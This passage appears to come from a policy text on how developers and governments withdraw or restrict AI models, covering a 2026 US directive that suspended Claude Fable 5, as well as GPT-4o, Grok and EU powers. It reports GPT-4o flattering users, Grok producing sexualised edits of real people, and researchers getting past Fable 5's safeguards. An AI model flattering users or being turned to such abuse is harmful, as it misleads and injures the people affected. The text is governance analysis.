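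Companies have strong reasons to avoid the most drastic corrections, such as withdrawing a model. Customers whose products stop working may switch to a competitor, and the longer a model has been available, the more products depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, before anybody had built much on it. A developer withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks have used for a year would face far more resistance, including from people with good reasons to object.

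### Galactica, GPT-4o and Grok

Meta withdrew its Galactica demo in November 2022, three days after launch. Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers, and scientists quickly showed that it wrote convincing but false papers. Closing the demo protected casual visitors, who were most likely to believe the false text. But Meta had also published the weights, and researchers could still get them.

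The GPT-4o rollback mentioned earlier was more complete, because OpenAI hosted the model and still had the previous version. OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April as a stopgap, and the next day began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI could have avoided the rollback by giving their doubts more weight.

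xAI's response to abuse of its chatbot Grok was slower and began with a poorly chosen restriction. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok to edit photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or nearly so. After a public outcry and pressure from several governments, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers on 9 January. But paying for an account doesn't make someone less likely to harass a classmate, and the restriction took the tools away from harmless users who didn't pay. About five days later, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers too. This was a restriction on the harmful feature itself, which would have been the better choice from the start. It was still imperfect, since journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks obtained some sexualised images.

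### An order without a threshold

Until June 2026, the US government had mostly left such decisions to developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models".

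The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order stated that its section on model releases did not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval.

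Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners on 9 June, a week into those 60 days. The government had not yet finished its threshold or its framework. But it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Department of Commerce. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or giving any foreign person access to them, including foreign citizens who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known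 US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter had an immediate effect because it was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company without the usual public consultation. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Under a related rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

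A chip manufacturer can usually comply with a rule like this by refusing to ship to certain addresses, but Anthropic had no equivalent method. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, points out that people open accounts with an email address and aren't asked for their nationality. An IP address gives only a rough idea of where someone is, and a cheap privacy service can disguise it. Even an accurate location would not have established a user's nationality, because some Americans live abroad and the rule also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a German engineer in San Francisco.

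Many people also used Fable through other companies' products. A sales tool, for example, might send its users' questions to the model without telling Anthropic who those users were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

That left many customers with a substitute, but not always one they could use immediately. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that called the suspended models, including tools that automatically adopted the newest version. Businesses might also need to check the replacement against their own policies and their promises to customers, and all these checks take time.

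Lawyers disagreed about whether export law fitted the case. Lawfare, a legal publication, considered the framework at least plausible on its face, while an essay for the Harvard Law Review was more sceptical. Each answer from a hosted model reaches a user, but the letter required a licence for the models themselves, and the department had previously said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. Shevlane drew the same distinction between using a tool and holding the information inside it. Export law deals most naturally with people holding the information, and Fable's users could only use the tool.

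### The government's case

The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so its case must be inferred from other accounts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that US officials feared military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself had warned in April about the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview, and officials had grown more worried since.

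The immediate cause was the Amazon researchers' report on getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Mayer Brown, relying on public reporting, describes a concern that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. But Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known.

When accounts conflict like this, it can make sense to stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards, because a company can switch a hosted model back on but no one can undo an attack. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents this as the government's case and finds it persuasive.

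This argument is good for a short suspension and much weaker for a long one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a jailbreak is serious, and that a serious one would cause 100 units of harm a day. Closing the model would cause honest users 2 units of harm a day. The expected harm from leaving it open is 5 units a day, so the government should close it. If tests then reduce the chance to 1%, the expected harm falls to 1 unit a day, and each further day of closure does more harm than good. A government that stops access first therefore needs to run those tests quickly.

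### What weaker models could do

Every other model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws that Fable 5 found.

Kimi's success especially weakens the case for barring foreign users, because Kimi comes from a Chinese company. If it could do the same work as Fable, keeping Fable from foreign users didn't deny China any capability it lacked, at least for the tasks in the report.

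Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others could check it because the comparison models were available. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Stamos was also not neutral, because he was campaigning against the directive.

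The comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained with their method, and someone else might have taken the method further. Officials could reasonably have wanted to know how far the method could go before they reopened the model. Anthropic replied that neither this report nor any other had revealed a universal jailbreak. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

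This objection seems right. Every developer's filters have some weaknesses, so a useful standard has to account for how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Anthropic still wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process.

### The experts' letter

On 14 June, two days after the directive, more than 100 security experts and company leaders asked the government to lift it. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that they worried the restriction could help US adversaries more than it hurt them. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders have to follow policy but attackers don't.

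The experts' argument is strongest for Mythos 5, whose users were vetted organisations looking for flaws in their own systems. Cutting them off delayed repairs and did nothing to stop criminals who used other models. The argument is weaker for Fable 5, because its classifiers already blocked much of the security work defenders wanted to do. Losing access to it mainly hurt people whose work had nothing to do with hacking.

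In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress raised the broader worry that the directive was a significant new use of export controls, with consequences for the whole US industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), objected that the directive was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The order of 2 June had promised both and had said it did not create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the government used a different legal power to require one. This may have been lawful, but a developer reading the order could not have predicted it.

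### How access returned

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a group of vetted US organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. For several days, these organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the more heavily filtered one remained unavailable. It made sense to restore Mythos 5 first because the government and Anthropic knew who its users were, and these users had the most urgent defensive work.

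For Fable 5, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier described earlier, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that the Department of Commerce's AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were also that strong, the case for keeping the model offline until the new ones were ready was weak.

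The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan lists the conditions in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

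Reporting attacks is a sensible condition, but "if circumstances change" is a poor one because a business can't tell which change would end its access again. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and staff to help officials test them. Earlier testing could catch some problems before a launch, although the government had also tested Fable 5's safeguards. A procedure for handling evidence that arrives after launch would have helped more in June.

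### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced that its next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to trusted partners, at the government's request. There were about 20 partners, and OpenAI did not name them publicly.

It is slightly unclear who chose the partners. ABC News says the Trump administration approved them, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* reports that OpenAI shared their names with the government. A company that was left out would need to know who made the choice to know where to appeal.

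OpenAI's own tests gave mixed evidence about how dangerous Sol was. On a benchmark of writing exploits, Sol matched Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the parts needed for an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold, but acknowledged that the model might be more dangerous when combined with other tools. It gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

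OpenAI accepted the preview as the fastest route to a wider release, which it expected within weeks. But it objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that this would keep good tools from defenders and businesses. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials, with no law, process or oversight, were deciding company by company who got access.

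A preview before launch is much less disruptive than a recall. Nobody had built a product on Sol, so no product stopped working. The two companies' experiences suggest that a government with doubts about a model should raise them before release whenever it can. But Trahan's complaint also applies to previews. A security company on the list could use Sol for weeks before its competitors, and the public had no criteria for judging whether it deserved early access.

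The voluntary framework was supposed to provide some criteria. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework, and described a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the kinds of evidence that count or the way to challenge a decision.

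### The White House accord

The government's next step relied on companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

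1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator does the same from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

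The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committees is softer, as they "will aim to" meet by the same date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

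The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline and release several models before the first audit is complete.

None of the four layers clearly gives anyone the power to stop a release. A board committee that must make sure the company fixes problems could insist on withdrawing a model, which would be an improvement if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive. The external auditor can only report. The accord also leaves out important developers. Amazon, which published the weights of its model Ergo two days before the December meeting, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

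### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to make providers withdraw models. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, through an API or with deeper access. If it finds a serious and well-supported concern about large-scale risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.

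The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. It can fine a provider that ignores a required measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU's process answers several objections to the June directive, because the powers, possible measures and penalties are public. It will probably be slower, which is a drawback if attackers are already using a jailbreak. The EU can also act only in its own market, and it can't recall published weights either.

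It also cannot make an American company keep a model available. In June, European businesses lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision in Washington. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. A more immediate precaution for a European hospital or bank is to make sure its systems can switch to another supplier's model or to one it runs on its own computers.

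### Planning a withdrawal in advance

Before a dispute arises, a developer and a government could agree on criteria for restricting a model. The criteria should specify how much a jailbreak must add to what other available models can do, who tests this, and how soon. For example, an emergency restriction could expire after three days unless an independent laboratory confirms that the jailbreak gives attackers a significant new ability. Under such a rule, the government could have acted on 12 June but would have needed better evidence by 15 June to keep the restriction in place.

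The criteria should also cover how a withdrawn model returns to service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams describe a useful precedent from drug trials. When a participant in a COVID-19 vaccine trial fell ill, the company could pause the trial while an independent safety board investigated. The board then recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. The process can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial, but everyone involved knew who would decide and what they would examine.

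A partial restriction requires technical preparation. Fable 5 could already pass security requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so Anthropic might have widened that filter to cover all coding work for a few days. Programmers would have lost some performance, but the change wouldn't have affected translators or accountants. The directive didn't allow this because it restricted people by nationality, not by what they asked the model to do.

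Widening the filter would be a poor response to a universal jailbreak, since the attacker could get past the wider filter too. The developer would then have to limit the model to approved users or close it. A company that wants to be able to limit access needs a list of approved users beforehand, including the customers whose work is most urgent. It shouldn't have to collect passports from everyone else to prepare for an order it may never receive.

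Users also need to know what will happen to their work. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend writing possible restrictions into contracts and agreeing with customers in safety-critical fields on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. A developer often can't warn customers before a security restriction, because attackers would rush to use the jailbreak while it still worked. But it can notify them by email and through the API as soon as the restriction begins, and tell them which model is affected, what they can use instead and when to expect the next update.
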